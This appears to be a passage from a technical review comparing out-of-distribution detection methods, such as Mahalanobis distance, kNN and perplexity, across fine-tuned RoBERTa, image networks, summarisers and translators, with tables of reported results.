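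The table compares the released network with one fine-tuned in the ordinary way for ten epochs (passes through the training data). RTE contains sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia, and SST-2 contains short extracts from film reviews. In the last two rows, the familiar and unfamiliar texts come from the news site HuffPost but belong to different categories.

| Familiar and unfamiliar texts | Score | Released network | Fine-tuned network |
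|---|---|---|---|
| 20NewsGroups, RTE | MD | 1.000 / 0% | 0.945 / 28.5% |
| 20NewsGroups, RTE | kNN | 1.000 / 0% | 0.922 / 41.0% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | MD | 0.996 / 0.4% | 0.893 / 61.8% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | kNN | 0.967 / 21.0% | 0.865 / 74.1% |
| HuffPost, new categories | MD | 0.550 / 93.9% | 0.877 / 46.7% |
| HuffPost, new categories | kNN | 0.816 / 84.5% | 0.925 / 46.5% |

Fine-tuning made detection worse when the unfamiliar texts came from another collection, and much better when they came from the same one. This largely explains why the two teams' results differ. CLINC150's out-of-scope requests look nothing like newsgroup posts, so the released RoBERTa separated them perfectly from 20NewsGroups. Podolskiy and colleagues had to separate the same requests from other requests to a digital assistant, which are similar in length and style. Their task is closer to the HuffPost test, where fine-tuning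 also helped.

The near-perfect results may be weak evidence of how well the detector handles subtler changes of source. In the versions prepared for *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023), IMDB reviews average 231 words and SST-2 extracts about 10. As with Avg-Avg, the detector may have relied partly on length.

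### Contrastive training and the number of epochs

In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) tried to improve the hidden states by fine-tuning with a contrastive objective, like the one that helped kNN on images. Uppaal and colleagues tested this method on 20NewsGroups. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered the average FPR95 over the seven unfamiliar collections from 19.2% to 15.5% with MD, but raised it from 28.1% to 61.3% with kNN. A network trained to suit one distance score can therefore be a poor choice for another.

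The effect of fine-tuning also changed with the number of epochs. Between one and ten epochs on 20NewsGroups, the classifier's accuracy rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of RTE texts that MD accepted as familiar (the FPR95) rose from 22% to 28.5%. On IMDB, accuracy barely changed, from 93.8% to 93.9%, but the share of SST-2 extracts that MD accepted rose from 25% to 62%.

Uppaal and colleagues therefore recommend stopping fine-tuning early. They also tried training only a classification layer on top of an unchanged RoBERTa, which preserves the original hidden states. This classifier reached 61% accuracy on 20NewsGroups after 100 epochs, compared with 86% from full fine-tuning. One could instead use a fine-tuned network to classify and an unchanged one to detect text from unfamiliar sources, but this roughly doubles the computation.

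Even in the fine-tuned networks, hidden states gave better detection than outputs. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the FPR95 on 20NewsGroups against RTE was 68% for softmax confidence, 41% for kNN and 28.5% for MD.

Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved detection of unfamiliar texts from within one domain with all three training objectives they used. Their table lists identical figures for ordinary and contrastive training in all eight columns of the HuffPost test, so one of those rows may be a copying error. The third objective gave nearly the same result, so the gain over the released network doesn't depend on the row in doubt.

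### Where simpler scores did better

Baran and colleagues compared eight detectors on fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers, including kNN but not MD. Three of the other detectors are useful for comparison. Softmax confidence uses the classifier's output probabilities, the energy score uses the outputs before the softmax layer converts them into probabilities, and virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines these pre-softmax outputs with information from the hidden state.

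They trained one classifier on the seven largest categories of HuffPost headlines. The table gives the AUROC for several kinds of unfamiliar text.

| Unfamiliar text | Softmax confidence | Energy | ViM | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from other categories | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Tweets | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.906 | 0.998 |
| Yelp customer reviews | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.929 | 0.995 |
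| Shuffled words from familiar categories | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.607 | 0.676 |

ViM is the most elaborate of the four methods, but plain softmax confidence beat it on both sets of long reviews. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM performs poorly when the training texts are short and the unfamiliar ones are long; the headlines average about 10 words and the Yelp reviews 133. Two other recent methods, which modify or compare the classifier's outputs, did worse than softmax confidence in all 20 of the benchmark's tests.

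The kNN score beat softmax confidence and energy in all 20 cases. ViM beat kNN when classifiers trained on some newsgroup topics had to detect posts on other topics. For example, a classifier trained on computing topics detected posts about politics with an AUROC of 0.986 using ViM and 0.970 using kNN. Simple scores computed from the classifier's output, such as softmax confidence, were weakest when the source of the text changed but the task stayed the same. A classifier trained on IMDB detected Yelp reviews with an AUROC of 0.760 using softmax confidence and 0.975 using kNN.

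Even the best score, kNN, reached only 0.801 on HuffPost headlines from other categories. Uppaal and colleagues obtained 0.925 on the same news site with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, but the two teams divided the categories differently, and this choice can affect the result as much as the detector does.

Perhaps the most worrying results are for shuffled texts, which Baran and colleagues built by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a category. A person would recognise these texts as nonsense, but every detector classified many of them as in-distribution. Baran and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned classifier still works partly like a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. If the hidden state mostly reflects which words occur, words familiar from training will produce a hidden state close to those of the training texts, even in random order.

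### What classifier training does to the hidden states

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa groups texts mainly by source. Uppaal and colleagues found that the average states of the HuffPost categories were only about 3 degrees apart. Individual texts were about 9 degrees from their own category's average, so the differences between categories were small compared with the variation within them. After a single epoch of fine-tuning, the category averages were 89 degrees apart and the texts were 34 degrees from their own average.

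The released network did badly on new HuffPost categories because its states for all HuffPost texts formed one cluster, which included the unfamiliar categories. Texts from other sources formed separate clusters, which a distance score detects easily.

Podolskiy and colleagues found a similar pattern in RoBERTa after fine-tuning on CLINC150. The mean hidden states of the 150 intents were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0, and had almost the same length. The hidden states of individual requests lay close to these means, so in-distribution states varied mostly within about 150 dimensions, far fewer than the hidden state has.

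A classifier with 150 classes needs at most 149 directions to tell their averages apart. Training does little to preserve variation in other directions, and this can help or hurt detection.

Suppose the familiar states have variance 1 along a direction that doesn't help separate the classes, and an unfamiliar text deviates by 2 along it. The direction adds 2²/1 = 4 to the text's MD. Fine-tuning can then change the hidden states in several ways:

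- If it shrinks everything along that direction tenfold, the variance becomes 0.01 and the deviation 0.2. The contribution is still 4.
- If it shrinks the familiar variation tenfold but the unfamiliar deviation only by half, the contribution rises to 1²/0.01 = 100.
- If it removes the unfamiliar deviation altogether, the contribution falls to 0.

Shrinking a direction therefore helps MD only if it affects familiar texts more than unfamiliar ones. That seems to have happened on CLINC150. When Podolskiy and colleagues split the distance into contributions from each direction, the OOD requests stood out in the directions after the 150th. RoBERTa before fine-tuning and the CNN did not show this pattern. The pattern also explains why ordinary distance, which doesn't divide by the variance, did far worse than MD on the fine-tuned network.

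Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect on texts from a different source. Uppaal and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned classifier maps such a text towards one of its known classes, so the text's hidden state moves from a separate cluster into the space between the class clusters, closer to the familiar texts.

Fine-tuning also helped in the more recent Gemma comparison from the previous section, at least for the kinds of unfamiliar text in that test.

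### Geometric properties that predict success

Ideally, one could check whether a network suits MD before any unfamiliar input arrives. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Janiak and colleagues looked for such a check in image networks. They used ImageNet as the familiar data and averaged the FPR95 over five collections of unfamiliar images.

The FPR95 of MD ranged from 25% to 57% across 21 networks, and classification accuracy predicted it poorly. One network classified 78.5% of familiar images correctly and had an FPR95 of 35.7%, while another classified 85.5% correctly and had a higher FPR95 of 40.2%.

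A better guide came from two properties of the familiar states. The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many directions the states vary in within a small neighbourhood. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances from a state to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

m = −1 / (the average of log(rⱼ / r_k) over the k neighbours).

The number of points within a radius grows faster with the radius in higher dimensions, so when there are many dimensions, most of a point's k nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th. Neighbour distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of about 1.4 dimensions, while distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. Janiak and colleagues used 50 neighbours for each point and averaged the estimates over the dataset.

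The second property is how quickly the within-class variance falls from one direction to the next. They sorted the variances from largest to smallest, took logarithms and fitted a straight line with slope s. A steep slope means a few directions account for most of the variation, and a slope near zero means the variation is spread evenly.

Networks with a low product m|s| tended to detect unfamiliar images better, with both MD and relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). The explanation for this correlation is less convincing. Janiak and colleagues describe a trade-off in which states with few local dimensions need compact classes, which they associate with a steep slope. But few local dimensions and a shallow slope give a low product.

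They also offer a more mechanical account. Write δ for the deviation of a state from its mean. MD can then be split exactly into two factors:

MD = ‖δ‖² × (p₁/λ₁ + … + p_d/λ_d),

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i and pᵢ is the share of the squared deviation in that direction. The first factor measures the size of the deviation, and the second depends on where it points. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 0.25, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a size of 4. Their second factors are 0.25 and 4, which gives the MDs of 1 and 16.

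If familiar images differ greatly in the second factor, their scores spread out even when all the deviations are equally large. The threshold that accepts 95% of them may then have to be high, so it also accepts more unfamiliar images. Janiak and colleagues measured the spread of the logarithm of MD on familiar images and tried to predict it from the dimensionality and the shape of the variances. The median rank correlation was 0.54, but the correlation varied widely between networks. The prediction therefore reflects a general tendency but would be unreliable for choosing a detector for a particular network.

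### Removing differences in length

The lengths of the state vectors can also distort the covariance estimate. Mahalanobis++ (Müller and Hein, 2025) divides every state by its length before computing MD. Sun and colleagues had already used this normalisation for kNN.

Suppose half of the familiar states have length 5 and half have length 15, and sideways deviations grow in proportion to length. The short states typically deviate by 0.5 along some direction and the long ones by 1.5, so the overall variance is 1.25. If an unfamiliar state of length 5 deviates by 2, four times the typical amount for its length, this adds only 2²/1.25 = 3.2 to its MD. A familiar state of length 15 that deviates by 3, twice the typical amount for its length, gets 3²/1.25 = 7.2 added to its MD.

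After each state is divided by its length, the typical deviation is 0.1 for both groups, so the variance is 0.01. The unfamiliar state now adds 0.4²/0.01 = 16 and the familiar one adds 0.2²/0.01 = 4, so the unfamiliar state correctly contributes more.

Janiak and colleagues generalise this to a normalisation with an adjustable strength β:

z / ‖z‖^β.

Dividing a state z by ‖z‖^β keeps its direction and changes its length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1−β). At β = 0 nothing changes, and at β = 1 every state has length 1, as in Mahalanobis++. At β = 0.5, lengths of 4 and 100 become 2 and 10. Negative values of β exaggerate the differences in length, so at β = −1, lengths of 4 and 100 become 16 and 10,000.

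To choose β without unfamiliar images, they computed m|s| for values between −2 and 2 and took the most pronounced turning point, which was usually a maximum. Low products went with good detection across networks, but they argue that this correlation need not hold when one adjusts a single network. The table gives the average FPR95 over the 21 networks.

| Score | No normalisation | Length 1 | Chosen β |
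|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| RMD | 38.3% | 37.5% | 37.3% |

Most of the gain came from fixing the length at 1, and choosing β added little on average. Fixing the length helped 17 of the 21 networks and harmed the other four. It lowered the FPR95 of MD from 43.6% to 29.8% on one network and raised it from 25.3% to 28.2% on another. After normalisation, MD was about as good as RMD on average.

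These networks all process images, so the results may not carry over to text. The class averages that Podolskiy and colleagues measured in fine-tuned RoBERTa differed in length by less than 2%. If individual texts vary as little, normalisation would have little effect in that model. A network that hasn't been trained as a classifier might behave differently.

### The objection that distance answers the wrong question

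Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores or normalisation can't fix the basic problem. The user wants to know whether an input came from a different source, but a distance score only tests whether the input's hidden state is far from the familiar ones. A network may give an unfamiliar input an ordinary hidden state, and the score then misses it.

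In one experiment, an image classifier was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. The features that distinguish cats from vehicles also fit dogs, and the training task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. If the hidden states for cats and dogs overlap almost completely, no other distance could do much better.

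To estimate how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector is never trained on labelled unfamiliar examples, so the researchers treat this classifier's remaining error as irreducible. On a difficult set of images from classes outside ImageNet, the error was still above 5% for the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data.

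However, the word "irreducible" is too strong. An earlier example showed that a linear classifier can fail completely on two groups that differ only in variance, while a Mahalanobis score separates them. The experiment gives a useful estimate of how much information the states contain, but not a strict limit on every distance score.

Their second argument is that irrelevant directions can dilute the relevant difference even when the hidden states contain it, as in the earlier simulation. Li and colleagues reduced the states to between 32 and 256 directions, using unfamiliar images to find the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of MD by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so no single set chosen in advance would suit them all.

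A third argument is that a more accurate density model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar points follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The best model of the familiar points, a Gaussian centred at 0, flags points far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, scores larger values as more unfamiliar and reaches 0.921. As with kNN, the best ranking depends on the ratio of the familiar and unfamiliar densities, and a model of the familiar data estimates only the familiar density.

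The same effect appeared in a real image network. Moving the covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis distance towards the identity matrix made it a worse description of the familiar states but steadily improved detection.

### How far pre-training answers the objection

The cats and dogs example depends on what the network learned to do. A classifier with three categories can discard almost everything about an image that doesn't help tell them apart. RoBERTa learned to predict missing words in a large and varied collection of text. Topic, style and source all help with that task, so training encourages the network to represent them, even if a later user cares about only a few categories. Uppaal and colleagues achieved near-perfect detection with the released network, and further classifier training made detection worse. Both results fit this explanation.

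The image experiments partly support this. Li and colleagues found that larger networks with broader pre-training represented more of the differences between familiar and unfamiliar images. They stress that the improvement was slow, and that the best detector still performed much worse than the linear classifier trained with unfamiliar examples.

Pre-training doesn't remove the problem of irrelevant directions. On the new HuffPost categories, MD reached 0.550 with the released RoBERTa, while kNN reached 0.816 on the same hidden states. The states therefore contained information that MD did not use. Even kNN accepted 84.5% of the unfamiliar texts at the usual threshold, far too many for practical use.

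The density argument is harder to answer with familiar data alone. Li and colleagues object that RMD uses only familiar data, which is true of the usual version for classifiers. But the version for text generators takes its second density from a separate background set of web text.

The background still has to resemble the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues added a third class, for everything else, to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, and trained that class on cups and skyscrapers. The classifier then correctly assigned bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, to the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A collection of web pages is far more varied than cups and skyscrapers, but it could fail in a similar way if the unfamiliar texts resemble the reference set more than the web pages.

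## Distance scores compared with the likelihood of text generators

A text generator assigns a probability to every token it outputs, and many generators can also assign one to every token of their input. A detector can therefore flag any text to which the generator assigns a low probability, without using hidden states or a reference set. This method works well in some tests and fails badly in others. Two teams that tried it on the same translation task got nearly opposite results.

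### Why unfamiliar data can be more likely

In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models on photographs of animals and vehicles and found that the models gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs.

A Gaussian example shows how this can happen even if the model fits its training data perfectly. Suppose familiar points have 1,000 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar points have the same mean but a variance of 0.25. The squared distance from the mean averages 1,000 for familiar points and 250 for unfamiliar ones. The log-density of an unfamiliar point is therefore about 375 higher, and practically every unfamiliar point looks more likely than every familiar one. Images of house numbers are similar, because their pixels vary less than those of ordinary photographs. Mahalanobis distance (MD) would also fail on the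 Gaussian example, because it uses the same squared distance.

The most probable examples can be very untypical. Suppose each token of a 100-token text is a common word with probability 0.9 and a rare word with probability 0.1. A typical text has about ten rare words and a perplexity of 1.38, and statisticians call the set of such texts the typical set. A text with no rare words has the lowest possible perplexity, 1.11, but occurs only about once in 38,000 texts. A detector can allow for this by flagging texts whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. This would catch the unfamiliar points in the Gaussian example, but it can't separate familiar from unfamiliar data when their likelihoods are similar.

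In 2019, a team led by Jie Ren published a second fix, which divides the likelihood by that of a background model. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) applies the same idea to hidden states.

### Densities change with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh made a more basic objection, which applies even to a perfect density model. Low density can't define an anomaly, because a change of coordinates that keeps all the information in the data can reverse which of two points has the lower density, as an earlier example showed.

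The same objection applies to densities fitted to hidden states. Linear changes of coordinates don't affect MD, because the covariance matrix changes to match, but nonlinear changes can. Suppose the reference values are 1, 10 and 100. The value 0.1 then has an MD of 0.68 and 150 has an MD of 6.4, so 150 looks more unfamiliar. If we take base-10 logarithms, the reference values become 0, 1 and 2, the MDs become 6.0 and 2.1, and 0.1 looks more unfamiliar. Each layer of a network applies a nonlinear transformation of this general kind, so the choice of layer is partly a choice of coordinates.

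In principle, a ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies the reference density and the background density at a point by the same factor, which cancels. RMD has this advantage only approximately, because it replaces the true densities with fitted Gaussians, and a Gaussian that fits well in one set of coordinates may fit badly in another.

Järve and colleagues defend density as a score by proving that it gives the best possible AUROC when the unfamiliar data is spread evenly over the space. But evenness also depends on the coordinates. For example, values spread evenly between 1 and 100 bunch up near 2 when converted to base-10 logarithms. Anyone who uses a density as a score is therefore in effect guessing where unfamiliar inputs will fall. Järve and colleagues suggest that the space can always be transformed to make the guess right, but they leave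 the proof to future work.

This objection does not apply to the likelihood of a text. Token sequences are discrete, so the generator gives each one a probability instead of a density, and there is no volume to stretch. But perplexity depends on how the model splits text into tokens, because it averages over them.

### The likelihood of an input and the perplexity of an output

Two different quantities go by the name of perplexity in this research. A decoder-only model can compute the probability of a text that somebody gives it, by predicting each token from the ones before it. This is the likelihood of an input. PEGASUS, the summariser from earlier sections, can't do this with an article, because its encoder reads the article without assigning probabilities to it. It assigns probabilities only to the summary it writes. If the summary has tokens y₁, …, y_T and the article is x, its perplexity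 is

exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x)).

Input and output perplexity can behave very differently. A person wrote the input, which may contain anything, while the model generated the output, usually by searching for text to which it assigns high probability. Output perplexity therefore tends to be low whatever the input, and it measures the model's confidence in its own words.

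Output perplexity also can't be computed until the model has generated text. Hofmann and colleagues timed PEGASUS on a batch of 32 articles. Encoding the articles took 28 milliseconds, computing their MD took half a millisecond, and generating the summaries took 35 seconds. When a score on the input rejects an article, the model can skip generation, which takes nearly all of this time.

### Which kinds of shift likelihood detects

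In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) studied the likelihood of inputs. They divide a text's features into semantic features, which help to predict its label, and background features, which don't. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. A book review has different background features but similar semantic ones, so moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift. If a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, that is a semantic shift.

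Write φ_s for the semantic features and φ_b for the background features, and assume that the two are independent and that φ_b doesn't depend on the label y. Then

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s | y) p(y), while p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b).

A perfect classifier's probabilities don't depend on the background features, so its confidence can't reveal a background shift. The likelihood of the text does depend on them, so it responds to both background and semantic shifts. However, variation in the background features can hide a semantic shift, much as uninformative directions dilute MD. Arora and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a simulation with 200 features.

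They then compared two detectors of similar size on real texts. The first was a RoBERTa classifier with softmax confidence as its score. The second was GPT-2, a small decoder-only model, which they trained further on the familiar texts and used to compute perplexity. They chose perplexity over the probability of the whole text because that probability depended heavily on the text's length.

The table gives the AUROC for some of their 14 pairs of datasets. Each example in SNLI, MNLI and RTE is a pair of sentences, and the classifier decides whether one follows from the other.

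| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | Perplexity | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost, five largest categories | Other HuffPost categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Wikipedia, four categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp customer reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB film reviews | Yelp customer reviews | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
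| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| RTE | SNLI | Background | 0.812 | 0.451 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

Confidence performed better than perplexity in both semantic comparisons, and perplexity performed better in 11 of the 12 background ones. The exception was MNLI against RTE. MNLI mixes several genres by design, so GPT-2 may have learned to assign high likelihood to a wide range of text. The results for SNLI, which is narrower, are consistent with this explanation. Perplexity separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.967 when SNLI was the familiar set, but only 0.757 when MNLI was.

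Confidence was worst at detecting out-of-distribution text when the classifier was still accurate on that text. The SST-2 classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews (94.4%) than on its own test set (93.8%), so there was no reason to expect lower confidence on the reviews. Arora and colleagues note that in such cases adapting the model to the new domain may be better than rejecting the text.

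Both detectors generally failed on datasets built to expose a model's shortcuts. Repetition easily fooled the language models, because a repeated phrase is very predictable and so gets a high likelihood. Repetitive text is a real-world version of the text with no rare words.

Arora and colleagues did not test distances on hidden states, but some of their dataset pairs also appear in the studies from the previous section. For IMDB reviews against Yelp reviews, Baran and colleagues reported 0.975 with the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score on a fine-tuned RoBERTa, while perplexity reached 0.779. For IMDB against SST-2, Uppaal and colleagues reported 0.996 with MD on the released RoBERTa, while perplexity reached 0.969. The teams prepared the data differently, so only the large gap on IMDB against Yelp means much. On new HuffPost categories, MD on the released RoBERTa (0.550) was about as weak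 as perplexity (0.602), which makes sense because neither model had learned the familiar categories.

So distance can behave like likelihood or like a classifier, depending on how someone trained the network.

### Distance against perplexity on summaries

Ren and colleagues (2022) compared distance scores with likelihood on text generators. They trained a summariser on BBC articles from the XSum collection and tested it on five other collections. CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom (38 publications) contain news from other publishers. The other three are far OOD and contain Reddit stories, forum discussions (ForumSum) and chat dialogues (SAMSum). The table gives the AUROC.

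| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Output perplexity, average of ten runs | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Output kNN | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
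| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Perplexity detected chat dialogues fairly well but did worse than chance on CNN/Daily Mail, because the model tended to assign higher likelihood to its summaries of these out-of-distribution articles than to its summaries of BBC articles.

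The second row shows an attempt to improve detection with perplexity by running the model ten times with random parts of the network switched off and averaging the results. This helped on the far-OOD data but took ten times the computation, and detection on CNN/Daily Mail stayed at chance. A separate model that checks whether the article supports the summary did no better on CNN/Daily Mail, with an AUROC of 0.440.

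RMD and logistic regression had an advantage over perplexity because they also used web pages as background data. Output MD used none and still reached 0.944 on CNN/Daily Mail. Most of the gap between perplexity and the distance scores therefore came from using hidden states, and only a little from the background data.

The background data mattered more for scores on inputs, where it raised the AUROC on CNN/Daily Mail from 0.651 to 0.828. Ren and colleagues suggest that output scores worked better for summaries because bad summaries, such as irrelevant or repetitive ones, look very different from the human-written summaries in the reference set.

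Ren and colleagues conclude that kNN is not as good as MD or RMD. Most of their results support this, but kNN beat both on CNN/Daily Mail inputs, reaching 0.887. They took k = 1,000 from image experiments in which the reference set had about a million examples. If kNN used the same 10,000 articles as the Gaussians, the distance to the thousandth neighbour is a much less local measure here than in the image experiments. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that another k might have worked better, but choosing one would have required validation data.

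Logistic regression had the highest AUROC on both news collections, but RMD better distinguished degrees of unfamiliarity. RMD scored news from other publishers between BBC news and chat dialogues, whereas logistic regression gave all the unfamiliar collections similar scores. This matters to someone who wants to accept news from other publishers and reject chat dialogues.

A distance score can also be used to locate the unfamiliar part of a text. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from an article and recomputed the score. In an article that contained stray tweets with emojis, removing the tweets made the article score as more familiar, while removing the main text made it score as less familiar.

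### Translation and the "law" set

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a network on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a standard translation benchmark. Their unfamiliar data included other news collections, comments from Reddit, and texts from five specialised domains: law, medicine, information technology, the Koran and film subtitles.

Output perplexity had an AUROC below 0.5 on six of the nine sets. On the IT texts it was 0.343, so the model was usually more certain about unfamiliar sentences than about familiar ones. Two separate models that estimate translation quality reached at most 0.724. Output RMD reached at least 0.786 on every set except law, and input RMD was slightly better on eight of the nine sets.

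No method detected the law texts. The best score, input MD, had an AUROC of 0.511, and output RMD had 0.355. To look for an explanation, Ren and colleagues measured the share of distinct words in each test set that also occur in a sample of the training data. The share was 48.8% for law, 45.4% for held-out sentences from the training source, and at most 40.7% for any other set. The model also translated the law texts better than the held-out sentences. By these measures the law texts were as familiar as the in-distribution ones, and they were labelled OOD only because they came from a different collection, so the low AUROCs should not be counted as a plain failure of the detectors.

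The choice of background data made little difference overall. When Ren and colleagues replaced their background set of translated web sentences with ordinary English web sentences from C4, input RMD improved from 0.866 to 0.916 on one news collection but fell from 0.959 to 0.924 on the IT texts.

### The 2026 rerun on summaries

Hofmann and colleagues repeated much of this comparison to test their method AP-OOD, which learns how to weight tokens. They used the same summariser design and training data but 100,000 reference articles instead of 10,000. They left out ForumSum because its creators had withdrawn it. Their comparison also included entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, and Deep SVDD, which maps familiar states close to a fixed point.

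The table gives AUROC and FPR95, averaged over four unfamiliar collections. None of the detection methods was trained on outlier examples, although AP-OOD used some to choose its settings.

| Score | On inputs | On outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 0.638 / 63.2% |
| Entropy | – | 0.793 / 56.3% |
| MD | 0.884 / 39.7% | 0.860 / 41.5% |
| kNN | 0.804 / 60.6% | 0.885 / 39.0% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.916 / 27.8% | 0.883 / 32.3% |
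| AP-OOD | 0.989 / 4.7% | 0.964 / 16.3% |

All the scores on hidden states had a higher average AUROC than perplexity and entropy, which supports the main finding of Ren and colleagues. By FPR95, the one exception was kNN on inputs (60.6%), which did worse than entropy (56.3%). MD was clearly better than kNN on inputs, while kNN was slightly better on outputs. Hofmann and colleagues gave AP-OOD as many parameters as MD's covariance matrix has entries, so its lead does not come from having more parameters. A version with 16 times as many raised the AUROC on inputs to 0.994.

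Some of the figures differ sharply from the earlier ones. On CNN/Daily Mail, perplexity gave almost the same result in both studies (0.424 and 0.417), but output MD fell from 0.944 to 0.627 and the kNN score on inputs from 0.887 to 0.543.

A difference in set-up might explain the drop in output MD, though neither team tested this. Ren and colleagues fitted the output Gaussian to the states behind human-written summaries, whereas Hofmann and colleagues describe computing the reference states from the model's own outputs. A reference set of generated summaries may contain the model's usual faults and so make a faulty summary look more familiar.

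RMD was more stable. Hofmann and colleagues fitted it with 10,000 web pages as background data, and on CNN/Daily Mail it reached 0.814 on inputs and 0.934 on outputs, close to the earlier 0.828 and 0.958. Subtracting the background distance therefore recovered most of the performance that output MD lost in the rerun.

Logistic regression on the averaged states did better still with the same web pages. Its mean AUROC on inputs was 0.997, compared with 0.933 for RMD and 0.999 for a version of AP-OOD trained on the web pages. Someone with a good background set may gain little from AP-OOD, which is more complicated.

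### The conflict over translation

On translation, the two studies report conflicting results for perplexity itself. The table gives the AUROC of output perplexity and output MD for the eight sets that both used. The 2022 columns come from Ren and colleagues and the 2026 columns from Hofmann and colleagues.

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity, 2022 | Perplexity, 2026 | Output MD, 2022 | Output MD, 2026 |
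|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 0.343 | 0.913 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.867 |
| Medicine | 0.363 | 0.731 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.838 | 0.756 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.451 | 0.482 | 0.642 |
| News, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| News discussions, 2015 (development set) | 0.496 | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.628 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test set) | 0.494 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.635 |
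| Mean | 0.459 | 0.723 | 0.753 | 0.715 |

MD changed moderately between the 2022 and 2026 results, but perplexity changed far more, especially on the IT texts and the subtitles. On average, perplexity was useless in the 2022 results and slightly better than MD in the 2026 results.

A mistake about the direction of the score can't be the cause. Reversing the sign would turn the earlier 0.343 on IT texts into 0.657, still far below 0.913, and it would make the results on the Koran disagree.

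Neither paper explains why the results conflict, but the two teams did train their translators differently. Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000, with a different optimiser but the same batch size. One guess is that a network trained 20 times longer may become more confident in general, including about unfamiliar sentences, which could ruin perplexity as a score while leaving the hidden states usable. A simple test would be to compute perplexity at several points during a single long training run. The search method could also matter, since output perplexity depends on which translation the search finds.

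Hofmann and colleagues offer an explanation for a different contrast, between translation and summarization in their own experiments. An English sentence leaves a translator little freedom, so a good model should be confident on familiar sentences, and low confidence suggests that something is wrong. An article, however, has many good summaries. If a summary could start equally well with any of eight tokens, each has a probability of at most one eighth, even when the article is familiar. This uncertainty hides any uncertainty caused by unfamiliarity.

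The account is plausible and fits the 2026 results, where perplexity averaged 0.638 on summaries and 0.723 on translations. It doesn't fit the 2022 results, where perplexity averaged 0.730 on the five summary collections and 0.459 on these eight translation sets, although the tasks were the same and translation was just as constrained. Perplexity also looks good on translation partly because the other scores do worse there. In the rerun, the AUROC of output MD fell from 0.860 on summaries to 0.715 on translations.

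Hofmann and colleagues state that perplexity beat every other score except AP-OOD on translation outputs. Their results support this for FPR95, where perplexity had 77.1% and kNN 81.1%, but kNN had the better AUROC, at 0.744 compared with 0.723 for perplexity. All of these detectors would be poor in practice, since even AP-OOD, with an AUROC of 0.774, accepted 70.4% of the unfamiliar sentences.

Background data again changed the comparison. With 100,000 web sentences, output RMD averaged an AUROC of 0.791 in the rerun, compared with 0.819 on the same eight sets in 2022. RMD beat perplexity on average in both studies, so the results conflict mainly on how perplexity compares with scores that use only familiar data. Output RMD still did poorly on the law texts, with an AUROC of 0.304.

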